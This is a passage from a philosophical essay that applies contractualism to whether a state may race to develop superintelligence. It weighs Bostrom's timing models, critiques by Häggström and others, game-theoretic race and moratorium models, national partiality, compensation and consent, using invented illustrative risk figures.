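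If we add complaints together, an even smaller benefit to each foreigner, about 1 in 55,000 on average, would make the race permissible. This is because, at the assumed risk, the foreigners' total loss is only slightly larger than the citizens' total gain.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about human extinction, makes the strongest case that the gamble serves people who are already alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease runs a small risk of dying each day, and the risk adds up. An operation is much more dangerous on the day but could give her many more years. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't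 safe for anyone in it.

His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, which has probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

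(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

If the new medicine let people live such long lives, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97 percent. Even if it added only 20 years, launching would do so at any risk below one in three.

Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves out the value of future generations. Under the personal-reasons restriction, the foreigner cannot appeal to that value either. His argument therefore relies on the same kind of reasons as hers, so it is more useful to the state than an appeal to the progress of civilisation.

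### When a patient can wait for a better surgeon

A patient may do better to postpone a dangerous operation until surgeons have improved, as long as she is likely to live that long. Bostrom's later models ask how long humanity should wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous. Let *m₀* be the annual death rate before superintelligence, *m₁* the rate afterwards and *s* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If we care only about life expectancy, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

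(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *s*)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting loses more lives than it saves. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5 percent, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. His formulas then give these waiting times.

| What the model includes | Wait if the risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if the risk starts at 50 percent |
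|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3 percent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life twice as good after AI | none | 6.7 years |

In the second row, discounting the future favours waiting because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would bring. A better life after AI favours launching sooner. Bostrom also finds that very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a long wait is unnecessary, and that very slow progress does too because waiting would add little safety.

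The doubled quality of life in the last row is open to question. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value staying alive. But patients who thought excellent health would make life twice as good should have been willing to give up to six months. AI might bring wealth and other benefits besides health, but the study doesn't support a figure as high as two.

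In a further model, researchers can make safety progress fastest just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. In many of its scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This is only partly an argument for racing. A racing state has reason to develop AI quickly, but it may be unable to slow down at the end if a rival is close behind. Bostrom thinks a pause is most attractive when the leading developer uses up some of its own lead. He also says that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. If a race left no time for the final pause, foreigners would get the fast development he recommends without the precaution that is supposed to make it worthwhile.

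### What the models leave out

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He doesn't claim that the perspective of existing people is the only one that matters, and he warns that nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. The question that matters most to the foreigner is whether the citizens of a leading country would benefit more than everyone else. Bostrom recognises that they might, but says that such questions "fall outside the scope of this paper".

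In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström isn't reassured by these disclaimers. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim (here, that humanity should hurry) and retreats to a modest one when challenged (that certain assumptions favour hurrying). Häggström fears that the people who run AI companies will remember only the bold claim.

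There is some evidence for this worry. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the claim that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but a reader who saw only the heading would think that Bostrom had recommended a policy.

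Häggström also complains that the models measure people's well-being and largely leave out what they want. He suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth accepting in order to live to 1,000, they would be baffled rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He cites no survey, so this is a guess. Still, somebody who doesn't want to live a thousand years gains less from the gamble than the models assume.

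In online discussion of the paper, another critic cited a footnote according to which the probability of extinction could be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the first model also supports killing up to 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

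His reply is reasonable, but the example is awkward for ex ante contractualists too. If the victims are chosen at random, everyone has the same prospects under the lottery as under the shared gamble. Anyone who finds the lottery monstrous therefore has reason to doubt that good prospects for each person are enough to justify a policy.

### Slower AI or no AI

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. The foreigner is asking only for restraint, which would slow AI down, so the right comparison is between getting the benefits early and getting them late. Bostrom's timing models make that comparison, and their results favour haste much less than the first model's do.

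If AI is coming either way, a person who dies of cancer shortly before the cure arrives loses the same future as she would if AI killed her, so we can compare her chance of dying during the delay with the added risk of being killed by AI. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 75 in every 10,000. A race that brought a universal cure forward by a year could therefore reduce the average foreigner's chance of dying by up to 75 in 10,000.

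This is far more than the assumed risk of 1 in 10,000. Even a five-day head start would offset that risk if everybody got the cure as soon as it existed. On those terms, Bostrom's argument succeeds against the average foreigner's objection. But the running case fixes *r* without specifying how much time racing saves, and a longer head start would probably add more risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, giving up a year of that work adds about 200 in 10,000 to everyone's risk, much more than 75.

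The waiting times also rest on a death rate that is too high for the near term. Bostrom assumes 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the current rate. He gets this figure by spreading each person's risk of death evenly over her remaining years, but most people alive today are fairly young and will probably die decades from now. His model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. If the death rate stayed at its current level, the wait in the first row of the table, which starts from a 20 percent risk, would grow from eight months to about eleven years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait on these assumptions is between those two figures.

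The state can reply that slowing down might do more than delay the launch by a year. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. It could push research towards less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. On his figures, someone who never gets the new medicine because of a ban loses 1,360 of the 1,400 years she might have had. A 1 in 100 chance of a permanent ban would therefore be as bad for her as a 97 in 10,000 chance of dying at the launch.

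But this is mainly an argument for making restraint temporary. A state could slow down for a fixed period, or spend part of its lead on safety testing, without helping to build a worldwide ban. Under contractualism, the state must compare racing with alternatives like these, not just with the worst version of a pause. If countries developed the technology together and shared the results, foreigners might get the medicines sooner than they would from the winner of a race. Then *b* would be negative, and racing would deprive them of a benefit as well as adding a risk.

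### Two foreigners

An average benefit can hide large differences between people. Suppose that racing brings life-saving treatments forward by a year, and consider two foreigners, a sick man of 80 in a rich country allied with the racing state and a healthy woman of 20 in a poor country with few hospitals. The figures are again invented. Each chance of dying is the chance of dying during the extra year of waiting, and the treatments would prevent these deaths if they arrived in time.

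| | Man of 80 | Woman of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying in the extra year | 600 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Chance that racing brings the treatments a year sooner | 9 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Benefit from racing (*b*) | 540 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Added risk from racing (*r*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overall effect of racing | gain of 539 in 10,000 | loss of 0.5 in 10,000 |

The man should want the race, and the woman should not. If she had perfect access to the treatments, she should want it too, but only because the example assumes that they prevent every death. In Bostrom's model, the treatments reduce a person's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Getting them early wouldn't make someone who is already in that group less likely to die that year, though her life might improve in other ways.

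Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He adds that giving extra moral weight to people who are badly off would shorten the best wait before launch. This is persuasive about the old man but less so about the woman. Her poverty gives her more to gain only if the gains reach her, and being poor makes them less likely to reach her.

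Her complaint against racing is now half what it was, but the larger setback for her is the man's complaint against restraint, which is more than a thousand times as strong. If we compare complaints in pairs, she can't reject the race until the added risk passes about 270 in 10,000. Her objection therefore fails because of the medical benefits to someone else, even though the race is still a bad deal for her. An elderly citizen of the racing state would have an even stronger complaint against restraint, since the race would also protect him from domination.

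This is the problem of the single patient whom only faster AI could cure, repeated in every country. The problem is worse on the ex post view. Millions of people die every year, so if racing were sure to bring the treatments forward, somebody would almost certainly die because the state had held back. That person's complaint would carry nearly the full weight of a death, and each foreigner would have to accept a race with almost a 50% chance of killing everyone.

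Adding up the complaints prevents one very sick person's complaint from deciding the matter, but it no longer favours foreigners as clearly. If the year's head start reached just one foreigner in 400, and those it reached had average death rates, the gains would make the race permissible at a risk of 1 in 10,000. The earlier verdict against the race therefore depended heavily on the assumption that foreigners gain nothing. The state would still need good evidence that the treatments will come, that racing will bring them sooner, and that the added risk is so low.

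### Living under the winner

Racing could also leave foreigners worse off even if the AI never kills anyone. If getting AGI first could let a rival dominate the world, it could also let the racing state dominate foreigners.

We can include this danger by subtracting it from *b*. Suppose racing raises a foreigner's chance of domination by 1 in 100, the same amount by which it lowers a citizen's. Domination is a fifth as bad as death, so this is as bad for her as a 20 in 10,000 chance of death. If she gets no medical benefit, her total complaint is 21 in 10,000 against the citizen's 19 in 10,000, and she can reject the race. With these figures she can reject it at any added risk of death above zero, because the race only moves the danger of domination from one person to the other and endangers both their lives.

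A foreigner doesn't need the two dangers to be exactly equal. At the assumed risk of death, she can reject the race if it raises her chance of domination by more than 9 in 1,000. This may be her most effective objection, since it doesn't depend on adding other people's complaints to hers or on a large risk of extinction.

Not every foreigner can make this objection. People in a small country that the rival threatens may be safer if the racing state wins. Others may expect to live under one great power or the other in any case, so the harm to them is only the difference between living under one and living under the other. The objection is strongest for people in the rival state and in countries with no powerful friends. Under contractualism, the state can't answer these people by pointing out that its allies feel safer, because it must be able to justify the race to those in the worst position.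 But their complaint still has to be compared with the old man's, and his is stronger if the medical benefits are as large and as certain as in the example.

### People who would refuse a good bet

Two people with the same prospects may reasonably disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. In one model he therefore assumes that each extra year is worth less than the one before, making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. If we apply this to the first model, the highest risk worth taking falls only from 97 to 93 percent. For someone much more cautious, with an exponent of 0.1, it would fall to about 30 percent.

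Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that ex ante contractualism ignores differences in people's risk preferences. If a theory sets a single acceptable level of risk, some people could reasonably reject it because they are more cautious than the theory assumes. She proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below that level.

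The limit on how much risk an AI race may impose depends on whose attitudes to risk we average. If we count only the racing state's citizens, the people who bear most of the danger have no influence on the limit. If we count everyone exposed to the risk, about 96 percent of whom are foreigners, a nation can't use its own taste for risk to justify endangering a more cautious world. Counting everyone clearly fits contractualism better, because contractualism requires justification to each person.

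Still, an average leaves out anyone more cautious than average, and it seems such a person could object to Scharding's limit just as she objects to the others. Scanlon would probably resist giving each person her own limit, because he works with generic reasons. A widespread reluctance to gamble with one's life could count as generic, but an unusual terror of technology probably couldn't.

Caution also doesn't always favour restraint. It counts strongly against giving up 40 safe years for a dangerous chance of 1,400. But if AI is coming either way, the old man risks death with or without the race, and the more he dreads death, the more he may want the race.

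### Payment in advance

Even if a foreigner doesn't benefit directly from the race, the state might compensate her. Endörfer argues that compensation can make a risky activity justifiable on the ex post view if it leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been without the activity. That might be possible for an injury, but Endörfer counts death among the harms for which no compensation is possible. Since an extinction would leave nobody to compensate, the state would have to pay in advance everyone it puts at risk.

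Suppose $100 is just enough to make up for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Paying every foreigner that amount would cost $790 billion, or about $2,300 per citizen. At the same rate, the race is worth only $1,900 to each citizen, so if they had to pay this, the citizens would do better not to race. This again compares total losses with total gains, but in money instead of lives. The difference is that the foreigners would actually receive something, whereas a race justified by simply adding up complaints could leave them with nothing.

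Rich citizens might be able to afford the payments if poor foreigners would accept much less than $100. On the ex ante view, a smaller payment would remove a poor person's complaint as long as it outweighed the risk for her. But it is troubling if the people who would accept the least for being endangered are those who most need the money, particularly when the state intends to run the risk whether or not they accept the payment.

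Endörfer gives a reason to think that compensation isn't always enough. If a principle let anyone fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at another person's legs and then compensate the victim in full, people could reject it because of how it treats them, however generous the compensation. He quotes Peter Railton's remark that compensation should not become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

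### Whether a likely benefit replaces consent

The comparison with surgery leaves out the same obligation. A surgeon normally has to ask a conscious patient for permission, even when the operation is clearly in her interest. If the patient is unconscious and will die without treatment, the surgeon may assume she would agree and go ahead. Foreigners are like the conscious patient, because the state could ask them, or at least their governments.

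*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi ride. You are with your two closest relatives when a bridge starts to rise ahead of you. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing all of you, and you refuse. A state that joins an AI race might offer foreigners a much better balance of benefit and risk, but most of them will never get the chance to refuse it.

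Contractualism doesn't generally require actual consent for an act to be right, but it can support a duty to ask for it. People have strong reasons to want control over grave risks to their own lives, so they could reasonably reject a principle that let any foreign government gamble with their lives whenever it judged the odds to be in their favour. The government making that judgment would have a great deal to gain, so foreigners would have good reason to want an independent assessment.

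It is harder to say what would count as consent. Häggström admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. This would be much better than asking nobody, but a majority can't consent for the minority the way a patient consents for herself. If most voters were like the man of 80, the woman of 20 would still face a risk that she had refused and that wouldn't benefit her.

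The state cannot require unanimous consent for restraint either. The old man never agreed to die during a delay, and a rule that forbade both racing and restraint without his and the woman's approval would leave the state no permitted option. The state still has a stronger duty to consult her before it races than to consult him before it slows down, although the wrong decision would harm his prospects far more. Racing would create a new danger for her, while restraint would leave him with an illness that the state did not cause.

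## Whether every state could be permitted to race for its own citizens

So far, equally large complaints from citizens and foreigners have counted the same. Governments don't usually give them equal weight, and most of us don't want them to. A health minister who spent her country's budget wherever in the world it would save the most lives would be failing at her job. If a government may put its own people first, perhaps it may race on their behalf even when the added risk is above 1 in 1,000.

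Contractualism allows partiality, but only under principles that outsiders couldn't reasonably reject. A principle that lets parents favour their own children easily meets this test, since almost everyone has reason to want that freedom and every child has reason to want a parent who uses it. Much the same is true of governments. Each person needs an institution that takes responsibility for her safety, and a government that owed equal protection to eight billion people would protect none of them well. Contractualism can also count a citizen's interest in national security. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James notes that people have a personal interest in the nature of the society they live in, which can include its security.

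The foreigner can accept this principle because it lets her own government favour her in return. But this permission does little for her if her government is too weak to protect her, and people in weak states have the most to fear from a race between great powers.

Some philosophers think national partiality doesn't need this kind of permission from outsiders. David Miller argues in *On Nationality* (1995) that belonging to a nation is a relationship valuable in itself, and that it includes special duties to compatriots. Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that citizens owe each other a fuller kind of justice than they owe foreigners, because their state coerces all of them in their own name.

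But Miller and Nagel are mainly concerned with whom a state should help and how it should share out what its people produce. Neither thinks that a state may ignore the basic rights of foreigners. Their arguments therefore support giving citizens priority in defence more clearly than they support endangering other people to provide that defence, and the race does both. It isn't obvious that a 1 in 10,000 risk violates anyone's rights, so we should still ask how much difference partiality could make.

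### How much extra weight would help

Let *m* be the weight that a government gives its own citizens' claims, so that *m* = 5 makes a citizen's complaint count five times as much as an equal complaint from a foreigner. On the ex ante view, the foreigner can reject the race if *r* > *m*(*qh* − *r*). The break-even risk is therefore

*qh* × *m* / (1 + *m*)

The next table compares this with the result of adding everyone's complaints together, with the citizens' total multiplied by *m*.

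| Weight on citizens' claims (*m*) | Break-even risk, comparing in pairs | Break-even risk, adding complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,100 |
| 2 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 1,700 |

If we compare people in pairs, even extreme partiality does little to help the state justify racing. The break-even risk can't exceed 1 in 500, because at that level racing has no net benefit for the citizens, and giving their interests more weight doesn't change that. On the discounted ex post view, the extra weight makes no difference. The citizens whom a catastrophe would kill get it too, so their complaint against dying grows as fast as the citizens' complaint against domination, and the break-even risk stays at 1 in 500.

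Partiality matters much more if we add complaints together. At the assumed risk of 1 in 10,000, the race becomes permissible if a government gives its own citizens' complaints about 1.22 times the weight of foreigners' complaints. Someone who condemns the race because of the 790,000 expected deaths abroad must also believe that a government may give its own people at most slight priority when it endangers others.

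That belief is easier to defend than it sounds. A government may tax and conscript its own citizens for their common defence, but it may not conscript foreigners who have no part in it. If creating a danger is also worse than failing to remove one, the foreigner's complaint deserves extra weight. If someone doubles the weight of the citizens' claims because they are compatriots, and doubles the weight of the foreigner's because the state itself would be endangering her, the two adjustments cancel and the figure is again 1 in 1,000.

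### What happens when rivals use the same permission

If one government may give its own citizens a certain weight, its rivals may give theirs the same weight. Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, can both race. If only one races, it gains some protection and the other loses the same amount. If both race, these advantages cancel out, but each state's race still adds 1 in 10,000 to everyone's chance of death. The table shows how each person's prospects change compared with neither state racing, in ten-thousandths of a death.

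| | Citizen of A | Citizen of B | Person in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | +19 | −21 | −1 |
| Only B races | −21 | +19 | −1 |
| Both race | −2 | −2 | −2 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by choosing the selfish option whatever the other does, but both do better if neither chooses it than if both do. Racing improves the prospects of A's citizens by 19 in 10,000 whether or not B races, and the same is true for B. Yet if both states race, everyone is worse off than if neither does.

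A principle that let both states race would therefore do badly on Scanlon's test. If both would use the permission, nobody gains compared with general restraint, so anyone can reject the principle if it adds any risk at all. National partiality doesn't help justify it, because partiality would only give extra weight to the citizens' own losses.

The advantages might not cancel completely. If the United States and a much weaker rival both raced, Americans might keep some of their protection. For a third-country foreigner, the break-even risk for each race would be the surviving share of *qh* divided by twice the number of racing states. If each race carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, she can reject the general permission when two states race and less than a fifth of the protection survives, or when five race and less than half survives. Citizens of the weaker rival can reject it in any case, because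 any protection the Americans keep leaves them worse off, and they also share the added danger.

### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the prisoner's dilemma misdescribes the race. They start with scores that represent the case for racing, then revise them twice. The scores below are for one of two identical states.

| | Case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
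|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the score for a mutual race because racing increases several dangers, including nuclear war and loss of control. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. The second revision makes winning less attractive because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead grows.

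Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy on the final scores. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. A state scores 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never scores lower, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race makes racing the better choice.

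Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a better case when they argue that one state's choice affects the other's. A state that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too. Suppose the rival would then certainly race, so that racing scores 1. Restraint scores 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is more than one in three. The exact fraction means little, since they intend their scores only to rank the outcomes. But the example shows that a government can have good selfish reasons for restraint without being sure that its rival will hold back.

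### When a moratorium serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a more detailed model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it may still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*. The greater the uncertainty, σ, the less a state improves its chance of winning by skipping precautions.

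For evenly matched states, the formulas in the model's appendix give these thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) and uncertainty (σ) | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is below both thresholds, the states race even though they know the danger. If it is above both, they pause whether or not they trust each other. If it is between the two, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise, so the outcome depends on trust.

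When the states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the other state races to overtake it. Suppose the values in the first row hold and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once *C* is above 1.4, but the state behind won't pause until *C* is above 3.6. Between those values, the weaker state's citizens would be risking everyone's lives to escape a disadvantage, which makes it hard to defend a rule that lets any threatened state race.

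In the running case, if domination is a fifth as bad as death, the loss from dying is five times the loss from being dominated. On a scale where winning is worth 1 and domination 0, death is worth −4, so *C* is 4. With the first row's values, each state should pause if it can trust the other to do the same. With the greater uncertainty in the second row, each should pause regardless. However, these results assume that a racing winner carries a 15 percent risk, which is far more than 1 in 10,000.

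The model also shows that the running case strongly favors the racing state. In the model, a state gets ahead only by giving up safety. With the first row's values, a state that accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk while its equal rival paused would improve its chance of winning by about 2.5 in 10,000. In the running case, the same risk improves its chance by 100 in 10,000. Better chips or more talented researchers might give a state an improvement that large, but then it could presumably keep some of the advantage without racing so dangerously.

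Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium isn't necessarily against a state's interests, but they don't claim that the conditions for one already exist. Their model has only two states that each choose once, and they expect that adding more competitors would make a moratorium rational in fewer cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two players, but acknowledges that the real one may involve smaller states and private companies.

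*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar problem among companies, which divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. If states behave the same way, a government's decision to race is poor evidence that the race is good for its citizens.

 

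Models like these can show what competitors will do and which outcomes are stable, but a stable outcome may still be one that bystanders could reasonably reject. Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out people outside the two competing states, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise treats the United States and China as the two main actors. To include everyone else, we have to ask which principle both powers could justify to them.

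### Racing freely, racing in reply and seeking agreement

The most permissive principle would let a state race freely whenever racing would make its own citizens safer. The citizens of a rival that falls behind have good reason to reject this, and so do people in countries that cannot compete. A country without advanced chips or large AI companies gets nothing from a permission to race, so its people can't accept the principle as a fair exchange in which each government looks after its own citizens.

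Under a stricter principle, a state may *race only if a rival does*. If both powers followed it and could see what the other was doing, neither would start. It also lets a state protect its citizens from a rival that ignores the principle. Once B is racing, A's citizens lose 19 in 10,000 if A holds back, while A's race adds only 1 in 10,000 to the risk for a foreigner in a third country. If A has no better response, that foreigner can't reject the principle on the ex ante view.

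Under the principle, B's citizens have no claim to the advantage they lose when A joins the race, because their government was never allowed to seek it. Their prospects fall from +19 to −2, a loss of 21, which is greater than the 19 that A's citizens would lose by holding back. If we compared only these losses, A would have to let B win, but Scanlon's test is a comparison of principles.

Under this principle, a government may start racing because it wrongly believes that a race has begun. If each of two governments has a 1 in 10 chance of making that mistake, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will start racing when no race exists, and the other will then face a real one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that believing in a race can create one in this way. Writing in 2025, they thought no AGI race was yet under way, partly because governments were investing relatively little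 in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. A foreigner could therefore reject a version of the principle that let governments act on mere suspicion.

The third principle, *seek agreement first*, requires a state to make a serious attempt to arrange mutual restraint, and allows it to race only if that fails and a rival goes ahead. The attempt could leave its citizens less protected, since the rival might use the time to gain a lead. Suppose that both states will race unless they reach an agreement, which would spare everyone an added risk of 2 in 10,000. If the talks have a one in four chance of success, A's citizens can't reasonably reject them unless failure would take away more than a fifteenth of the protection that racing provides. If the chance is only one in ten, the limit falls to a forty-fifth. So a government must be willing to risk a lot of that protection when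 an agreement is likely, but very little when it is nearly hopeless.

People in countries that can't compete should generally prefer this principle, because it reduces the danger to them and they have no race of their own to give up. They could still object to an agreement in which the two powers shared control of the technology and dominated everybody else. A sick person who needs new medicines soon could object to the delay, although talks needn't stop medical research.

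Whether the talks are serious depends on what they could achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its promises, from enforcement, which penalizes breaking them. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. But rivals can cooperate on narrower matters, such as safety testing and preventing misuse, without agreeing to stop racing. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War.

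A state might also deter its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. If deterrence protected citizens as well as racing did and endangered fewer people, the foreigner could insist on it. But sabotage could escalate to missile strikes on data centres, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war. A foreigner therefore has no clear reason to prefer deterrence.

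International law may already require something like the third principle. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base it on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of that principle. A duty to reduce the risk wouldn't automatically forbid a race, but a state that refused even to discuss limits would struggle to claim that it had complied.

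### If one state's restraint leaves the danger in place

A defender of racing will reply that one state's restraint achieves very little. If its rival is going to build dangerous AI anyway, foreigners will face most of the danger whether or not the state races, and its own citizens will lose their protection if it holds back.

The model of Roussel and colleagues supports part of this reply. With evenly matched states and the first row's values, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both race and about 12.3 percent if only one does. Joining a race therefore adds about 2.7 percentage points to the risk, while starting one when the rival is pausing adds about 12.3. The foreigner's complaint against a state that starts a race is more than four times as strong as the complaint against a state that joins one.

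It doesn't follow that joining is permissible. If we add the running case's assumption that domination is a fifth as bad as death, joining the race improves the prospects of the state's own citizens by about 266 in 10,000. But it worsens a third-country foreigner's prospects by about 274 in 10,000, so she can reject it, though only just. Starting the race would be bad even for the state's own citizens. Slightly different assumptions would reverse the result about joining, so it would be unwise to rely on it. But a state can't assume that its contribution is negligible just because others are racing too.

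The defender can even claim that racing makes foreigners safer. Suppose a reckless rival racing alone would have a 30 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and a more careful state would have a 10 in 10,000 chance of doing so if it won. If the careful state enters with an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 20 in 10,000. The added risk, *r*, is then negative, and the foreigner should be glad that the state is racing.

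That benefit disappears if competition makes the rival much more reckless. If the rival's risk rises to 50 in 10,000, the overall risk is back to 30, and any further haste by either state makes foreigners less safe than if the careful state had stayed out. A government that uses this argument therefore has to show that it will remain careful under pressure and that its entry won't make its rival much more dangerous. It also can't use the argument to start a race against a rival that would otherwise have held back.

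### One step, a whole programme or a general practice

Even a single state's race may involve many dangerous decisions. The state might train a series of more powerful systems, connect them to weapons and let them do more of the work of building their successors. If ten such steps each add an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone, together they add about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred add about 1 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect some catastrophic risks to continue long after the first AGI, so winning might not end the series.

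The same foreigner bears all these risks, so she can add them up without relying on anyone else's complaint. But the benefits must be added up over the same steps. If each of ten steps reduced a citizen's chance of domination by another 1 in 100, the programme would give the citizen protection worth 200 in 10,000 at a risk of 10 in 10,000. The citizen's complaint against restraint would still be nineteen times the foreigner's, as it is for one step.

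Protection can't keep growing like that, since nobody's chance of domination can fall below zero. If all ten steps together reduce that chance by only 1 in 100, the protection is worth 20 in 10,000 and the added risk is 10 in 10,000. The citizen's complaint and the foreigner's are then equal. If an eleventh step adds no protection, the foreigner can reject the programme.

A government could hide this by claiming at every step that stopping now would deprive its citizens of the whole 1 in 100 reduction. It would then be using the same benefit to justify ten separate risks. A critic who adds up the risks of a hundred steps and weighs them against the benefit of one makes the opposite mistake.

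Judging the steps separately causes a further problem if the protection comes only at the end. Suppose a programme needs twenty steps, which together carry a risk of 20 in 10,000 and produce protection worth the same amount. The foreigner can reject it at the outset, because the citizens gain nothing overall. But once the state has survived eleven steps, the remaining nine add a risk of only 9 in 10,000 and still promise the full 20. The citizen's complaint against stopping is now 11 in 10,000, which exceeds the foreigner's 9 in 10,000, so she can no longer reject the remaining steps. A state could therefore make its race permissible by ignoring her objection for long enough. To prevent that, we have to judge the whole programme when the state commits to it, and reassess it as the evidence changes.

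James offers a good reason to choose the larger unit. The risk of killing someone on one drive to the shop may be too small for a driver to take into account, but it can matter to a regulator who knows that people make thousands of such trips. What someone must consider depends on what she can know. An engineer who approves one training run may see only that step, but a government that plans and funds the whole programme can see every step, so it can't defend the race by judging each one separately.

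Dougherty argues that two common beliefs conflict. One is that we mustn't give many people small benefits instead of saving someone's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit. If we do the second often enough, somebody will probably die so that many people can have small benefits. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* replies that this argument relies on an ambiguity in the scope of "permissible". For example, a host may allow any guest to take the last slice of cake without allowing all of them to take it.

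Similarly, a principle might permit any one step in the race without permitting the whole series. The race is also a simpler case than Dougherty's, because the foreigner bears every risk herself and gets no benefit in return. Sridharan has recently addressed the subject in *The Composition of Risk* and *The Moral Evaluation of Repeated Risks*, but it remains open.

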